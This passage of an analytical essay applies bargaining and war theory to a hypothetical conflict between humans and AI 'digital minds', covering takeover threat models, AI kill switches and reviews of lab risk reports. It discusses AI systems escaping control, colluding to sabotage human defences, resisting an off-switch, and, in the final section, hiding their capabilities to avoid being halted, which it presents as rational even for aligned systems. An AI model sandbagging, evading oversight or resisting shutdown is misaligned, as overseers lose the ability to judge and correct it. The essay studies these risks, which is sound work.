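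Vermeer thinks AI programs are more likely to work than the other two responses, but that none of the three is reliable, so preventing such a crisis is essential. The conclusion is bleak partly because the paper considers only actions with global reach that one country could take alone. It leaves out cutting the power to particular data centres, and any attempt to deter or persuade the AI. Vermeer expects countries would have better choices if they agreed on a plan in advance. Humans would also do much better if they acted early, because switching off one building on the first day is far easier than tracking down copies of the AI around the world a month later.

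### Means that nobody can foresee

All these studies deal with threats and defences that people already understand. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that a superintelligence would win by means that humans cannot foresee. They think the outcome of such a conflict is predictable in the same way that anyone can predict the chess program Stockfish will beat a beginner without knowing which moves it will play. In an earlier essay, Yudkowsky imagined sending the plans for an air conditioner to people in the Middle Ages. They might manage to build it, but the cold air would surprise them because they did not know how a gas's temperature depends on its pressure. A superintelligence might likewise defeat humans with something they had examined and thought harmless.

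History gives this argument some support. No general in 1930 could have planned a defence against the atomic bomb, because nobody had yet discovered nuclear fission. But turning that discovery into a weapon took years of work and enormous factories. A digital mind might also have to run experiments and build things, which would give humans some chance of noticing, unless it disguised the work as ordinary research. The argument is also very hard to test, since its supporters can answer any proposed defence by saying that a superintelligence would think of something else. That doesn't make it wrong, but it means that whether humans could resist depends almost entirely on how large the gap in ability would be.

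### Would defence keep up?

Vitalik Buterin (2025), co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, argues in *My response to AI 2027* that the gap in power between AI and humans might be smaller than pessimists assume. In one version of *AI 2027*, a scenario by Kokotajlo and others, a superintelligent AI kills almost everyone with biological weapons in 2030. Buterin objects that the scenario gives the leading AI godlike powers but barely improves everyone else's defences, even though it includes cures for cancer and perhaps ageing by 2029. In his view, if the strongest AI can cover the prairies with factories, the second-strongest should be able to fit people's buildings with sensors, lamps and air filters.

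Buterin illustrates this with a rough calculation for airborne diseases. Cleaner air might reduce transmission fourfold, telling people at once that they were infected might reduce it threefold, and strengthening their immune systems might reduce it by a factor of 1.5:

4 × 3 × 1.5 = 18

A person with measles infects about 12 to 18 others in a population without immunity. Defences that cut transmission 18-fold would lower that to between 0.67 and 1, so an outbreak would no longer grow. The 18-fold figure combines guesses about three defences, and an intelligent attacker would look for ways around each one. Buterin accepts that a biological war with an AI would be extremely dangerous, but thinks that a high chance of even partial failure could deter an AI already in a powerful position.

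Similar reasoning applies to hacking and persuasion. Developers with AI systems that were very good at finding flaws could fix their software before releasing it. Buterin adds that if 100 million superintelligent copies could not write secure code for the systems that keep people alive, superintelligence must be less powerful than the scenario assumes. Somebody facing an extremely persuasive AI could get advice from a slightly weaker one that was loyal to them. At first, it might be enough to give politicians, officials and key programmers this kind of adviser.

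Buterin's case assumes that the hostile AI does not control all the world's police and defence forces, cannot hack every country's defences at once, and does not dominate public information so completely that nobody tries to prepare. Even then, most of the new defences would come from AI systems. If the best systems were secretly working together, they could fail to invent a crucial sensor or vaccine, or supply one that didn't work. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027* argued that people could perhaps tolerate misalignment in weaker AIs but not in the most powerful ones. Kokotajlo challenged Buterin to write a rival scenario showing which defences people could start building now and where events would take a different course.

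How much the second-strongest AI could help humans also depends on decisiveness. If its help gave them half their attacker's force, they would have a real chance of winning when decisiveness was low, but a much smaller one when it was high.

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI with humans who have AI tools, not with humans alone. People today are far more powerful than Stone Age people because they have better technology, not better brains. Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI will not do much better than trained people, especially teams with simple tools, at forecasting political events or persuading others to act against their own interests. An AI far better than any unaided hacker might have only a small advantage over a security team with good software.

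AI Futures Project's *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* replies that AI will probably start improving itself within two to ten years, and that the resulting systems will be too capable for such calculations to matter. Chess suggests that each view could be right at a different time. For some years after computers overtook the best players, a person working with a chess program could beat the program alone. Today the person seems to add almost nothing. If the same happened in war, humans with AI tools would be only as strong as the tools, and it would matter a great deal whether the tools were loyal.

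### Which side would digital minds take?

Digital minds might fight on both sides, at least while competing companies are building them. *LessDoom*, a blog post about *AI 2027*, lists four companies with AI systems at roughly the same level and adds a hypothetical Chinese competitor. A misaligned AI that wanted to take over would have to do so without the other systems noticing, or persuade all of them to help, which would work only if they were misaligned in the same way.

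Developers train their systems by similar methods on much of the same text, so one mistake could give many systems similar unwanted goals. Loyal machines could also change sides, possibly faster and in larger numbers than human soldiers defect. In a paper on robotics, RAND warns that a single software update may be enough to make millions of robots serve hostile AI.

Another danger is that humans could lose control even if their alliances with digital minds hold and their side wins. *Could a single rogue AI destroy humanity?* discusses the argument that aligned AIs could fight as hard as rogue ones, so the outcome would depend on numbers. If the fighting became bad enough, the aligned AIs could store humans as digital copies until it was over. The post's scepticism about this plan is justified, because people stored on a drive could not influence the war or make their protectors wake them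 up afterwards.

Humans would probably be divided too. RAND's study of extinction lists human helpers among the things an AI would need to cause it, and an AI could recruit them with money, lies or the promise of victory over a rival group, much as Cortés found local allies in Mexico. Others might join because they believed that digital minds deserved to be free. Brain emulations might side with humans or with other digital minds. An emulated soldier might at first be strongly attached to a living family, but after one calendar year at 1,000 times human speed, that soldier would have experienced a thousand years, mostly among other emulations.

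The sides are hard to predict, so there is a good case for defences that work against any attacker. *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult, but we should try* points out that a society able to stop a superintelligence from doing harm would also be protected against a rogue state or company whose AI was perfectly obedient. Secure software and clean air, for example, would help in either case.

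### The danger from current systems

Some AI systems have already escaped human control for short periods. According to *AI models are escaping their cages. It's time for a kill switch* (2026), an opinion article on US congressman Ted Lieu's website, OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, and roamed the internet unchecked for four days. AI companies are building emergency switches to stop such systems, but Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) reports that researchers don't yet know whether humans could stop a system designed to evade them.

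METR, an organisation that assesses the risks of advanced AI, has reviewed Anthropic's claim that its models posed a low risk of catastrophe as of July 2026. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, thought the claim was probably right, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and were not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk. Their review was fairly brief and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or remove passages from it, but did neither.

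AI's limited capability will not protect humans for long if developers keep making their models more capable. In November, METR published a second review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), this time with extensive access to Anthropic's private data. METR again agreed that the July models posed little risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for AI that can automate research.

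## Why would unequal sides fight instead of settling?

War destroys things that both sides want, so even a side that is almost sure to win could do better by settling for most of what it wants. If digital minds and humans fought anyway, something must have stopped them from finding a deal they both preferred to war, or from trusting each other to keep it. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) treats war as a lottery in which both sides suffer losses whoever wins, and asks why rational leaders do not divide the prize beforehand.

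### The bargaining range

Suppose that A, the digital minds, and B, the humans, are in dispute over a pot of resources worth 1. If they fight, A wins with probability p, and the winner gets whatever remains after the war has destroyed a fraction d of the pot. Goldstein uses this version of the model. A can expect p(1 − d) from a war, so it will accept any peaceful share at least that large. B can expect (1 − p)(1 − d), so it will accept any division that leaves it at least that much. The bargaining range, the set of peaceful divisions that both sides prefer to war, therefore gives A a share between these two limits:

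lower limit = p(1 − d)

upper limit = 1 − (1 − p)(1 − d)

The table shows an even contest and a lopsided one when war would destroy a fifth of the pot (d = 0.2):

| A's chance of winning | A's share | B's share |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.40 to 0.60 | 0.40 to 0.60 |
| 0.99 | 0.792 to 0.992 | 0.008 to 0.208 |

The range is 0.2 wide in both cases. The upper limit minus the lower limit always equals d, whatever the value of p, because the sides are bargaining over the part of the pot that war would destroy. A very unequal contest therefore leaves as much room for a peaceful deal as an even one.

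A settlement that both sides prefer to war can still be very unequal. If the digital minds can make a single final offer, they will demand the most that humans would accept rather than fight, and humans facing a 99 percent chance of defeat will get 0.8 percent of the pot. That might still be more than they have now if digital minds made the economy large enough, but humans would have almost no say over the rest.

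### When victory is cheap

The fraction d does not show how the losses from war are divided between the two sides. In the lopsided case, A loses an average of 0.198 from fighting and B only 0.002, because B would almost certainly have ended up with nothing anyway. Fearon gives each side its own loss, cA and cB, which can include deaths and other harm that does not come out of the pot. The range then runs from p − cA to p + cB, although A's share cannot exceed 1.

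Counting deaths makes the weaker side's bargaining position worse. If humans thought the deaths in a war would be as bad as losing a tenth of everything at stake, a 1 percent chance of victory would not be worth fighting for. They would rather hand over everything than fight, and digital minds that bargained hard could make them do so.

If fighting would do A no damage and A has a 99 percent chance of winning, it will refuse any share below 99 percent, so humans can keep at most 1 percent. If A is also certain to win, the range of possible settlements vanishes and A has no reason to leave humans anything. Even humans who could not win would therefore benefit from being able to damage A, because A might accept less than everything to avoid the losses it expects.

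The costs of fighting also encourage settlement only if they matter to whoever decides to fight. Fearon leaves out of his analysis leaders who enjoy the benefits of a war while soldiers and citizens suffer, though he thinks such cases are very important in practice. Goldstein worries that politicians might start a war against AI systems to distract voters from unemployment. Some scholars think Argentina's rulers invaded the Falkland Islands in 1982 for a similar reason, to distract people from problems at home. A digital mind in charge of thousands of copies might care little about losing some of them.

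Another assumption is that the sides can divide the pot as finely as they like. Some prizes, such as control of an off switch, seem hard to split. Fearon doubts that many disputes are truly indivisible, since one side can pay the other, link the dispute to a different one, or agree to draw lots. Mafia families have apparently avoided wars by allocating construction contracts by lottery. Powell (2006) argues that some bargain exists even over an indivisible prize, and that the difficulty is getting each side to keep to it. This is a commitment problem, in which both sides would gain from a deal but at least one can't be trusted to keep it later. Large, rapid power shifts are an important cause of such problems, because a side that expects to grow stronger can't easily make a convincing promise not to ask for more.

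### Disagreement about who would win

Even if both sides would keep a deal, they may not find one if each is too confident of victory. Suppose that A puts its own chance of winning at a, and B puts its own chance at b. A will want at least a(1 − d) and B at least b(1 − d), so they can both be satisfied only if:

a + b ≤ 1 / (1 − d)

When d is 0.2, the limit is 1.25. Two sides that each believe they have a 60 percent chance of winning can still settle, but at 70 percent each they cannot. If digital minds correctly put their chance at 99 percent, humans would have to put their own above 26 percent for bargaining to fail. If the war would destroy only 2 percent of the pot, a human estimate of 4 percent would be enough. A very small misjudgement can therefore start a one-sided war when the war would destroy little.

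Goldstein gives several reasons to expect misjudgements. Developers measure AI systems with tests, often multiple-choice ones, and nobody knows how to convert a test score into a chance of winning a war. Developers also know little about how their systems reach decisions, and a system that behaves predictably in testing may not elsewhere. Humans would have no earlier war against digital minds to learn from, whereas hostile countries have often fought each other before.

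Even if the outcome of a war is hard to predict, the two sides need not disagree about their chances, because both might be equally unsure. Goldstein agrees but thinks that digital minds and humans may draw different conclusions from the same evidence. Humans may also be overconfident. Someone who thinks of AI systems as obedient tools might put the human chance of victory at 1. If d is 0.2, no deal would then be possible with digital minds that put their own chance above 0.25.

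### How badly have people misjudged AI?

Recent forecasts give some evidence about human overconfidence. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of predictions with what happened. The general public and superforecasters, who have the best record of predicting world events, underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less, and the leaders of AI companies slightly overestimated it.

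| What forecasters predicted | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics (Todd) | 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test (Todd) | 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic (superforecasters) | $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
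| AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics (median of over 1,000 AI researchers) | about 2054 | apparently September 2026 |

Todd's forecasts for the two tests were higher than most. A government deciding whether it could win a war might well consult superforecasters or AI researchers, and both groups would have greatly underestimated how close AI was to such abilities.

The record is less one-sided than these examples suggest. Todd notes that forecasters correctly expected AI to have little effect on total employment and economic output by now. Power in a war may depend more on these economic effects than on mathematical ability. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that the median forecasts in another survey were mostly close. Respondents expected AI to score 40 percent on FrontierMath by the end of 2025, and it scored 40.7 percent. But they underestimated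 the score on Cybench, a test of hacking, by 20 percentage points, and hacking is probably the tested skill that would matter most in a war with digital minds.

All these people were predicting future systems. Leaders deciding whether to fight would be judging existing ones, which should be easier unless a developer or the systems themselves were hiding what they could do. The forecasts also show only how humans judge digital minds' strength, not how digital minds judge their own. Human overconfidence makes a deal harder to reach if digital minds judge their own strength correctly, but if they underestimated it, they would ask for less, which could offset the humans' error.

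### Why the two sides could not simply compare notes

Fearon objects that disagreement about strength cannot fully explain a war between rational sides. Two perfectly rational sides with the same information should reach the same estimate, so a lasting disagreement means that each knows something the other doesn't. They could share what they know, agree on the odds and settle. A full explanation must therefore include why they keep secrets when secrecy could lead to war.

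Japan and Russia had this problem in 1904, before Japan attacked and won the war that followed. Russian leaders were almost certain that they would win a war over Korea and Manchuria, while Japan's chief of staff thought his side had about a 50% chance if it attacked immediately. These estimates added up to nearly 1.5, so by the formula above a deal would have been possible only if war would destroy about a third of what was at stake. The Japanese knew from good intelligence and their army's recent reforms that they were stronger than they looked. But the Russians would have dismissed this as a boast, and proving it might have given away the plan of attack.

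Digital minds would have difficulty proving their strength without losing some of it. If they proved that they could break into a power grid by explaining how, humans would repair the flaw. If they only claimed to have a method, humans might assume they were bluffing. Humans with a secret way of shutting down data centres would have just as much reason not to reveal it.

The weaker side also has an incentive to exaggerate its willingness to fight, which makes its honest warnings hard to believe. Fearon shows how a stronger side can then choose to risk a war. Suppose A has an 80 percent chance of winning but does not know how much humans dread the fighting itself. They might dread it as much as losing 0.02 of the pot or as much as losing 0.15, with equal probability. A can demand 0.82 of the pot, which humans will accept in either case, or 0.95, which they will accept only if the higher figure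 is correct.

| A's own cost of war | Average result of demanding 0.95 | Result of demanding 0.82 | A's better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.865 | 0.82 | demand 0.95 and accept a 50% risk of war |
| 0.20 | 0.775 | 0.82 | demand 0.82 and have peace |

A side will risk war by making harsh demands when it would lose little by fighting. If digital minds could restore their losses from saved copies, they might make such demands in the hope that humans would give in. Sometimes humans would refuse, and the two sides would fight.

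States usually threaten much weaker opponents, yet these threats often fail, according to *Goliath's Curse*. One reason is that giving in once may invite further demands. A careful challenger could allow for this by asking for less or paying the weaker side, but its military strength makes it harder to know how much to offer. Fearon suggests that Finland and the Chechens fought wars against Moscow that they expected to lose to show that they would be hard to rule. Humans might resist digital minds for the same reason.

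Accepting an offer can also reveal weakness. *Fighting rather than Bargaining* (Fearon 2007) describes a government that makes offers to rebels but cannot promise to keep them. If the rebels accept a modest offer, the government learns that they are weak and cuts the next one. Rebels who foresee this have a reason to refuse even an offer they like, so the two sides may fight for long periods without negotiating seriously. People also need to believe they will be left alone if they obey. *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances* argues that this belief depends on the stronger side's power and its reputation for restraint. Digital minds would have no such reputation in their first war with humans.

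These incentives make war possible but not predictable. *War Is in the Error Term* argues that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, and that explaining why a particular dispute became a war is like explaining why a coin came up heads.

### Limiting a war that has already begun

Even after fighting starts, the sides might agree not to destroy everything. In a limited war, each side tries to improve its position in a later settlement, while in a total war each tries to disable the other completely. Goldstein describes the choice as a stag hunt, a game in which both players do best by cooperating but each will cooperate only if it expects the other to. The first number in each cell is the digital minds' payoff and the second is the humans':

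| | Humans wage total war | Humans limit the war |
|---|---|---|
| **Digital minds wage total war** | 0.1, 0.1 | 0.3, 0 |
| **Digital minds limit the war** | 0, 0.3 | 0.4, 0.4 |

If both sides limit the war, each gets 0.4, and a side that escalated alone would get only 0.3. If both wage total war, each gets 0.1, and a side that held back alone would get nothing. Each side's best choice therefore depends on what it expects the other to do. If q is the chance that the other side will hold back, restraint is worth 0.4q on average and total war is worth 0.1 + 0.2q, so restraint is better only when q is more than a half.

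The economist Thomas Schelling argued that enemies form such expectations using focal points, which are obvious stopping places that each side expects the other to notice. A coastline is one, because an army either crosses the water or does not. The line between conventional and nuclear weapons is another. In the Korean War, China and the United States kept the fighting on the peninsula.

Goldstein thinks a war with digital minds would lack most of these stopping places, because they work best when each side can retaliate in the same way. Countries spare each other's civilians partly to protect their own. Digital minds might have no civilians, since any AI system could be put to military use, and only humans would need a ban on biological weapons. Some data centres are also in cities, so humans might be unable to attack them without killing their own people.

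This argument is probably too pessimistic about bargains over places. The largest data centres are easy to see and count, so digital minds could leave cities alone as long as humans left those sites alone. Goldstein mentions a similar proposal by the physicist Leo Szilard, who suggested in 1955 that rivals could publish price lists for their cities. Humans could match each of their cities to a computing cluster. Goldstein also raises the idea of giving AI systems their own territory, perhaps in Antarctica, so that a war might be confined to it. Digital minds trained on human writing would also know which limits humans have respected. But bargains over places would work only while digital minds needed those sites, and hidden copies would make them less dependent on any one cluster.

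Fearon doubts that stag hunts cause wars, because two sides that only need to coordinate could talk. Talking may not be enough with Goldstein's payoffs. Even a side planning total war would promise restraint, because it would get 0.3 if its enemy held back and only 0.1 if the enemy didn't. The promise would therefore be weak evidence of what that side intended to do.

### Totschnig's prisoner's dilemma

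In a stag hunt, a side that trusts its opponent has no reason to attack. *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence* (Baumann, 2022) explains that players in a stag hunt abandon cooperation only out of fear, whereas in a prisoner's dilemma they also do so out of greed. Goldstein's game becomes a prisoner's dilemma if the payoff for attacking a restrained opponent rises from 0.3 to 0.5. Each side then does better by choosing total war, whatever the other does, so both get 0.1 instead of the 0.4 they would get if both showed restraint.

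The philosopher Wolfhart Totschnig thinks humans and an advanced AI could face a dilemma of this kind. In *War or peace between humanity and artificial intelligence*, Totschnig (2025) argues that writers on AI risk have concentrated on machines that pursue their assigned goals in unexpected and disastrous ways. He thinks they have neglected the possibility that an AI might see humans as a threat to its existence and deliberately try to eliminate them. If each side could destroy the other, the result might be all-out war. On his account, trying to control an AI could cause the catastrophe it was meant to prevent. He had already presented the argument at a computer ethics conference, in a paper with "prisoner's dilemma" among its keywords (Totschnig, 2023).

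Fearon describes a similar problem between two gunslingers. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, but both would rather live in peace than fight a duel. Without a sheriff, neither can trust the other. Meeting repeatedly doesn't help, because the first betrayal kills the victim, who then cannot retaliate.

Whether a settlement holds depends on how much a side gains by attacking first. Suppose two sides dispute something worth 1, the side that strikes first wins it 70 percent of the time, and each side loses 0.1 by fighting. Each can then expect 0.6 from a surprise attack, so no split can give both sides enough to keep the peace. If they fought without surprise, each would expect only 0.4. Both would therefore prefer an equal split to such a war, but neither could trust the other to respect the split. Humans might gain a great deal by switching off an AI before it could spread,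 and the AI might gain as much by disabling the switch.

Fearon doubts that the incentive to strike first is often enough to cause a war by itself. European leaders in 1914 believed strongly in striking first, but they had lived at peace with the same weapons before that summer. He thinks a first-strike advantage usually narrows the bargaining range and makes other problems harder to solve.

Totschnig's warning applies most clearly to an AI that wants to survive and is strong enough to threaten humanity, but that humans could still destroy. Humans may be able to control a weaker AI. An AI that humans could no longer harm would have little to fear from them, though it might still want what they had. Giving up control to reassure an AI would also leave humans exposed if it were hostile for other reasons. The warning is therefore a better reason to avoid needlessly threatening capable systems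 than to stop trying to control them.

### An opponent that has no need to bargain

Goldstein assumes that digital minds can anticipate what others will do and plan around it, so they would understand an offer to settle. Some critics think the whole comparison with war between states is a mistake, because they expect advanced AI to be more like a hurricane or an asteroid, which cannot negotiate, than a rival government. Their criticism does not apply to the digital minds Goldstein describes.

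The harder objection is that a digital mind might have no reason to accept a settlement if it could take what it wanted with almost no loss. Goldstein's argument excludes such opponents and covers only a middle range of power, but some critics doubt that this range is as wide as he supposes. If digital minds passed through it in a few months, humans might have very little time to make a deal, and afterward they might not even be able to negotiate terms of surrender.

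## What do continued upgrades do to the balance?

The time humans would have to reach a settlement depends on how fast the gap in capability grows. Suppose that digital minds and humans start out equal, that digital capability doubles every year, and that human capability doubles every 20 years, which is roughly how fast the world economy grows. After t years, the ratio between them is:

2^t ÷ 2^(t/20) = 2^(0.95t)

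That comes to about 27 to 1 after five years and 720 to 1 after ten. If capability translates directly into force, the contest success function gives humans these chances of winning, depending on decisiveness (m):

| Years since the sides were equal | Gap | m = 0.5 | m = 1 | m = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.9 to 1 | 42% | 34% | 12% |
| 3 | 7.2 to 1 | 27% | 12% | 0.3% |
| 5 | 27 to 1 | 16% | 3.6% | 0.005% |
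| 10 | 720 to 1 | 3.6% | 0.1% | almost 0 |

Goldstein's theory of war applies only while both sides have a real chance of winning. If that means a chance between 1 and 99 percent, this period lasts about 14 years at m = 1 but less than five at m = 3. In both cases, the sides become equal halfway through.

The yearly doubling is only an example, since capability has no single unit. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that the length of the tasks AI systems can reliably complete alone has been doubling about every four months, which is an eightfold increase each year. Military strength has probably grown more slowly, because it also depends on factories, power stations and robots.

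### Could humans keep up?

Genetic selection or better schooling would take about 20 years to produce more capable adults, and in that time digital capability in this example would grow a millionfold. Drugs and brain implants might work sooner, but doctors would have to test each one on people, and brain cells would still be slow.

Uploading looks more promising, because a person who became a brain emulation would run faster with every improvement in hardware. But that person would be a digital mind, and would help biological humans only if the emulation stayed loyal to them. An emulation that kept the brain's design might also improve more slowly than an AI system that engineers could redesign from scratch.

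Humans would do better to keep some digital minds on their side. If a tenth of all digital capability stayed loyal, the gap after five years would be about 6.6 to 1 instead of 27 to 1. However fast digital capability grew, the gap would never exceed 9 to 1, because the loyal tenth would grow too. This works only if the loyal systems get the same upgrades as the hostile ones, since a loyal system that fell a few years behind would be outmatched, as the humans would be.

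### Do returns to capability diminish?

Goldstein describes scaling laws, which relate a model's accuracy to the amount of data and computing power its developers use. Each tenfold increase in these inputs brings a predictable improvement, so developers must keep multiplying their spending to make steady progress.

Small gains in accuracy can bring large gains in what a system can do. Suppose that an attack on a power grid takes 20 steps and fails if any step goes wrong. A system that gets each step right 80 percent of the time succeeds in about 1 percent of attempts. At 95 percent accuracy it succeeds in 36 percent of attempts, and at 99 percent in 82 percent. This may help explain what researchers call emergent capabilities, which are sudden jumps in performance as models get bigger.

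Digital minds could also use their abilities to improve themselves, which Goldstein considers a third source of growing power. Whether this loop speeds up depends on whether better systems find improvements faster than the remaining improvements get harder to find. In the table, the first doubling of capability always takes a year:

| Each further doubling takes | Time to become 32 times as capable | Time to become 1,000 times as capable |
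|---|---|---|
| 30% less time than the last | 2.8 years | 3.2 years |
| the same time | 5 years | 10 years |
| 50% more time than the last | 13 years | 113 years |

Taken literally, the first row leads to infinite capability after three years and four months, so a shortage of something else, such as chips, would have to slow the growth. According to Mentat's *DeepMind argues against the singularity*, researchers at Google DeepMind expect a series of breakthroughs rather than one explosive leap, but say "runaway acceleration cannot be ruled out".

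### How much AI research does AI already do?

Anthropic estimates that Claude leads 26 percent of its AI research and development work (Campbell, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*, 2026). The estimate is for August, and the share in February was below 1 percent (IT之家, *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作*, 2026). Leading a task means that Claude does most of it from general instructions while people supervise. Claude did none of the measured work entirely alone. Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records and grouped them into 542 categories. Claude then studied how people did the tasks, and a separate Claude model graded how far AI had automated them, so the estimate depends on Claude's assessment of its own contribution.

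If Claude instantly finished the 26 percent of research work it leads, and everything else took as long as before, research would go about 1.35 times as fast. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), Anthropic said in August that AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. The Decoder reports that the company's engineers shipped eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. That research sped up so much less than code output is good evidence of diminishing returns, at least while people still have to decide what to build and check that it works.

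Google has reported less of an effect. In October, its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research, although AI was automating some parts of it. But in late November, Google DeepMind head Koray Kavukcuoglu called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). Both statements can be true if Kavukcuoglu meant that AI helps scientists with many tasks while something else, such as the supply of chips, still limits the overall pace. The safety report is probably the better evidence, since Kavukcuoglu was explaining a run of successful products.

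At OpenAI, AI agents did less work than the human researchers in June 2026. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports that the agents have since reached 3.1 workdays of effort for every eight hours of human labour. These figures measure hours of effort, some of which may achieve little.

Outsiders can check few of these claims. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, which covers a February 2026 report, notes that Anthropic relied heavily on unpublished evidence. Based on the available figures, AI seems to be taking over research work much faster than research is speeding up. Humans can reasonably expect the digital side to keep gaining, but nobody has shown that each gain speeds up the next.

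### Why a future loss of power can cause a war now

A side that expects to become weaker may attack while it still has a good chance of winning. Fearon and Powell explain this as a commitment problem, and a simple example with two periods shows how it works. In each period there is a pot worth 1. Humans would win a war now with a probability of 0.7, but their chance will fall to 0.1 in the second period. A war settles who gets everything from then on and destroys 20 percent of it. If humans fight now, they can expect:

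0.7 × 2 × 0.8 = 1.12

If humans keep the peace, the digital minds can give them at most the whole first pot now, worth 1. In the second period, the digital minds will offer only what humans could then expect from fighting, which is 0.1 × 0.8, or 0.08. Peace is therefore worth at most 1.08 to humans, and they prefer war.

Both sides could do at least as well with a deal as with a war. Fighting now is worth only 0.48 to the digital minds. If they instead gave humans 1 now and 0.12 later, they would keep 0.88, and humans would do as well as by fighting. But the digital minds can't credibly promise to give 0.12, because humans will accept 0.08 once the second period arrives. This shortfall of 0.04 leads to a war that destroys 0.4.

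If the humans' later chance were 0.3 instead of 0.1, peace would be worth 1 + 0.3 × 0.8, or 1.24, and they would not attack. They would break even at a later chance of 0.15. At the growth rates above, with m = 1, the humans' chance would take about two and a half years to fall from 0.7 to 0.3, and about four and a half years to fall from 0.7 to 0.1.

The example assumes that the rising side makes the offers and can hold humans to the least they would accept. If humans made the final offer in the second period, they could get 0.28, which would make peace worth 1.28. They would keep the peace if they expected to gain even a fifth of that period's bargaining range, or if war would destroy more than about 23 percent of what was at stake. So a falling chance of victory makes a preventive attack tempting without making it inevitable.

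Humans will also attack preventively only if they notice that they are losing ground. If they thought their chance of winning later would be 0.3 when it was really 0.1, they would keep the peace. Underestimating AI progress therefore makes a preventive attack less likely, unlike human overconfidence in the one-period model, which makes war more likely. But it leaves humans in a worse position afterwards.

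Digital minds, as the rising side, would rather wait, but they might also strike first if they expected humans to attack.

### Why sudden jumps are worse than steady growth

Some scholars think that Germany went to war in 1914 to stop Russia from gaining relative power. Goldstein also cites Israel's 1981 attack on an Iraqi nuclear reactor, which was meant to stop Iraq from getting the bomb. The attack did not start a wider war, but Iraq went on to pursue nuclear weapons in secret. Humans who destroyed one large data centre might similarly drive digital minds into smaller, better-hidden ones.

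Power shifts are most dangerous when they are sudden. Goldstein cites Fearon's argument that rational sides may still avoid war when power changes steadily. The sides can adjust their deal after each small change, so humans lose only a little by waiting for the next round. The rising side can make up for that loss with what it saves by avoiding war. If a single upgrade cut the humans' chance of winning a war from 0.7 to 0.1, there would be no intermediate deals. A fast shift also leaves the weaker side less time to find allies or build up strength.

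Goldstein lists Russia's completion of the Trans-Siberian Railway in 1904, the year Japan attacked, among the sudden shifts in power that made war more likely. The railway gave Japan a reason to attack sooner. Emergent capabilities in digital minds could cause similar shifts, which would be harder to predict than the completion of a railway.

A rising power that is content with its position may have less reason to demand new terms, so trade might help by keeping digital minds content. But digital minds that could always use more resources to pursue their goals would probably not stay content for long.

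### Bargains that are themselves about power

Some deals are hard to make because the thing being divided is a source of power. Israel captured the Golan Heights from Syria in 1967, and whichever country holds that high ground has a military advantage over the other. A side that gives up part of such an asset will be weaker in the next negotiation.

Goldstein expects humans and digital minds to have two disputes like this. The first is over self-improvement, which almost any ambitious digital mind would want and humans would have reason to forbid. Goldstein sees no obvious compromise, because allowing limited improvement would still allow a limited shift in power. This seems too pessimistic, since humans in the two-period example would accept any improvement that left them with at least a 15 percent chance of winning. Enforcing the limit would be the hard part, because a digital mind that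 had improved up to the limit would be better able to demand more.

The second dispute is over an off-switch. Humans with a working off-switch would be much more likely to win a conflict, so a digital mind that accepted one would give up most of its power and have to rely on a human promise not to use the switch unfairly. Here humans are the side that can't be trusted to keep their promise later, so a digital mind might resist the switch even if it had no other quarrel with them.

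### When would humans stop development?

In a second part of Mohseni's model, humans can respond to a coming power shift without going to war by halting AI development after the first period and keeping the deal they already have. If they let development continue, they must bargain again with an AI that is more capable, depends on them less and can do them more harm. Mohseni proves that humans will halt development if they expect the new deal to be worse for them than the old one. If they would halt at one level of AI independence and bargaining power, they would also halt at any higher level.

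Halting development can be a loss for both sides. Suppose the current deal gives humans 0.6 and the AI 0.4. Further development would produce a total of 5, but the AI would then give humans only 0.4. Humans therefore halt, although the AI could have given them 0.7 and kept 4.3. Mohseni shows that this loss is avoided if the AI can commit to humans' later share before development continues, or if it is aligned enough to give them a good share without a binding agreement.

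The result depends on humans being able to halt development together. If one company stopped, its competitors would carry on, and if one country stopped, others might take the lead. A group that expected to control the next generation of AI might also oppose a halt even if it would benefit humans in general.

### Why capable systems might hide their ability

Humans also need to know when to halt, and the threat of a halt gives capable systems a reason to appear weak. Mohseni supposes that humans would stop a highly capable AI if they recognised it. Let V be what continuing is worth to the AI and η be the chance that a test catches it hiding its ability. The AI gains by hiding if:

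cost of hiding < (1 − η) × V

If V is 10 and hiding lowers the AI's payoff by 2, the AI will hide its ability unless tests detect the hiding at least 80 percent of the time. Mohseni proves that under these conditions every highly capable AI hides its ability, whether or not it is aligned. Humans then cannot use tests to learn which systems are highly capable. The proof assumes that highly capable systems are fairly rare. If they were common, humans would suspect even a system with a poor score and might halt it.

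An aligned AI might hide because it expected to do a great deal of good if humans let it continue. Mohseni therefore argues that concealment is not evidence of misalignment. This argument applies only to AI systems that put some value on continuing, since one that cared only about letting humans make an informed choice would have no reason to hide anything.

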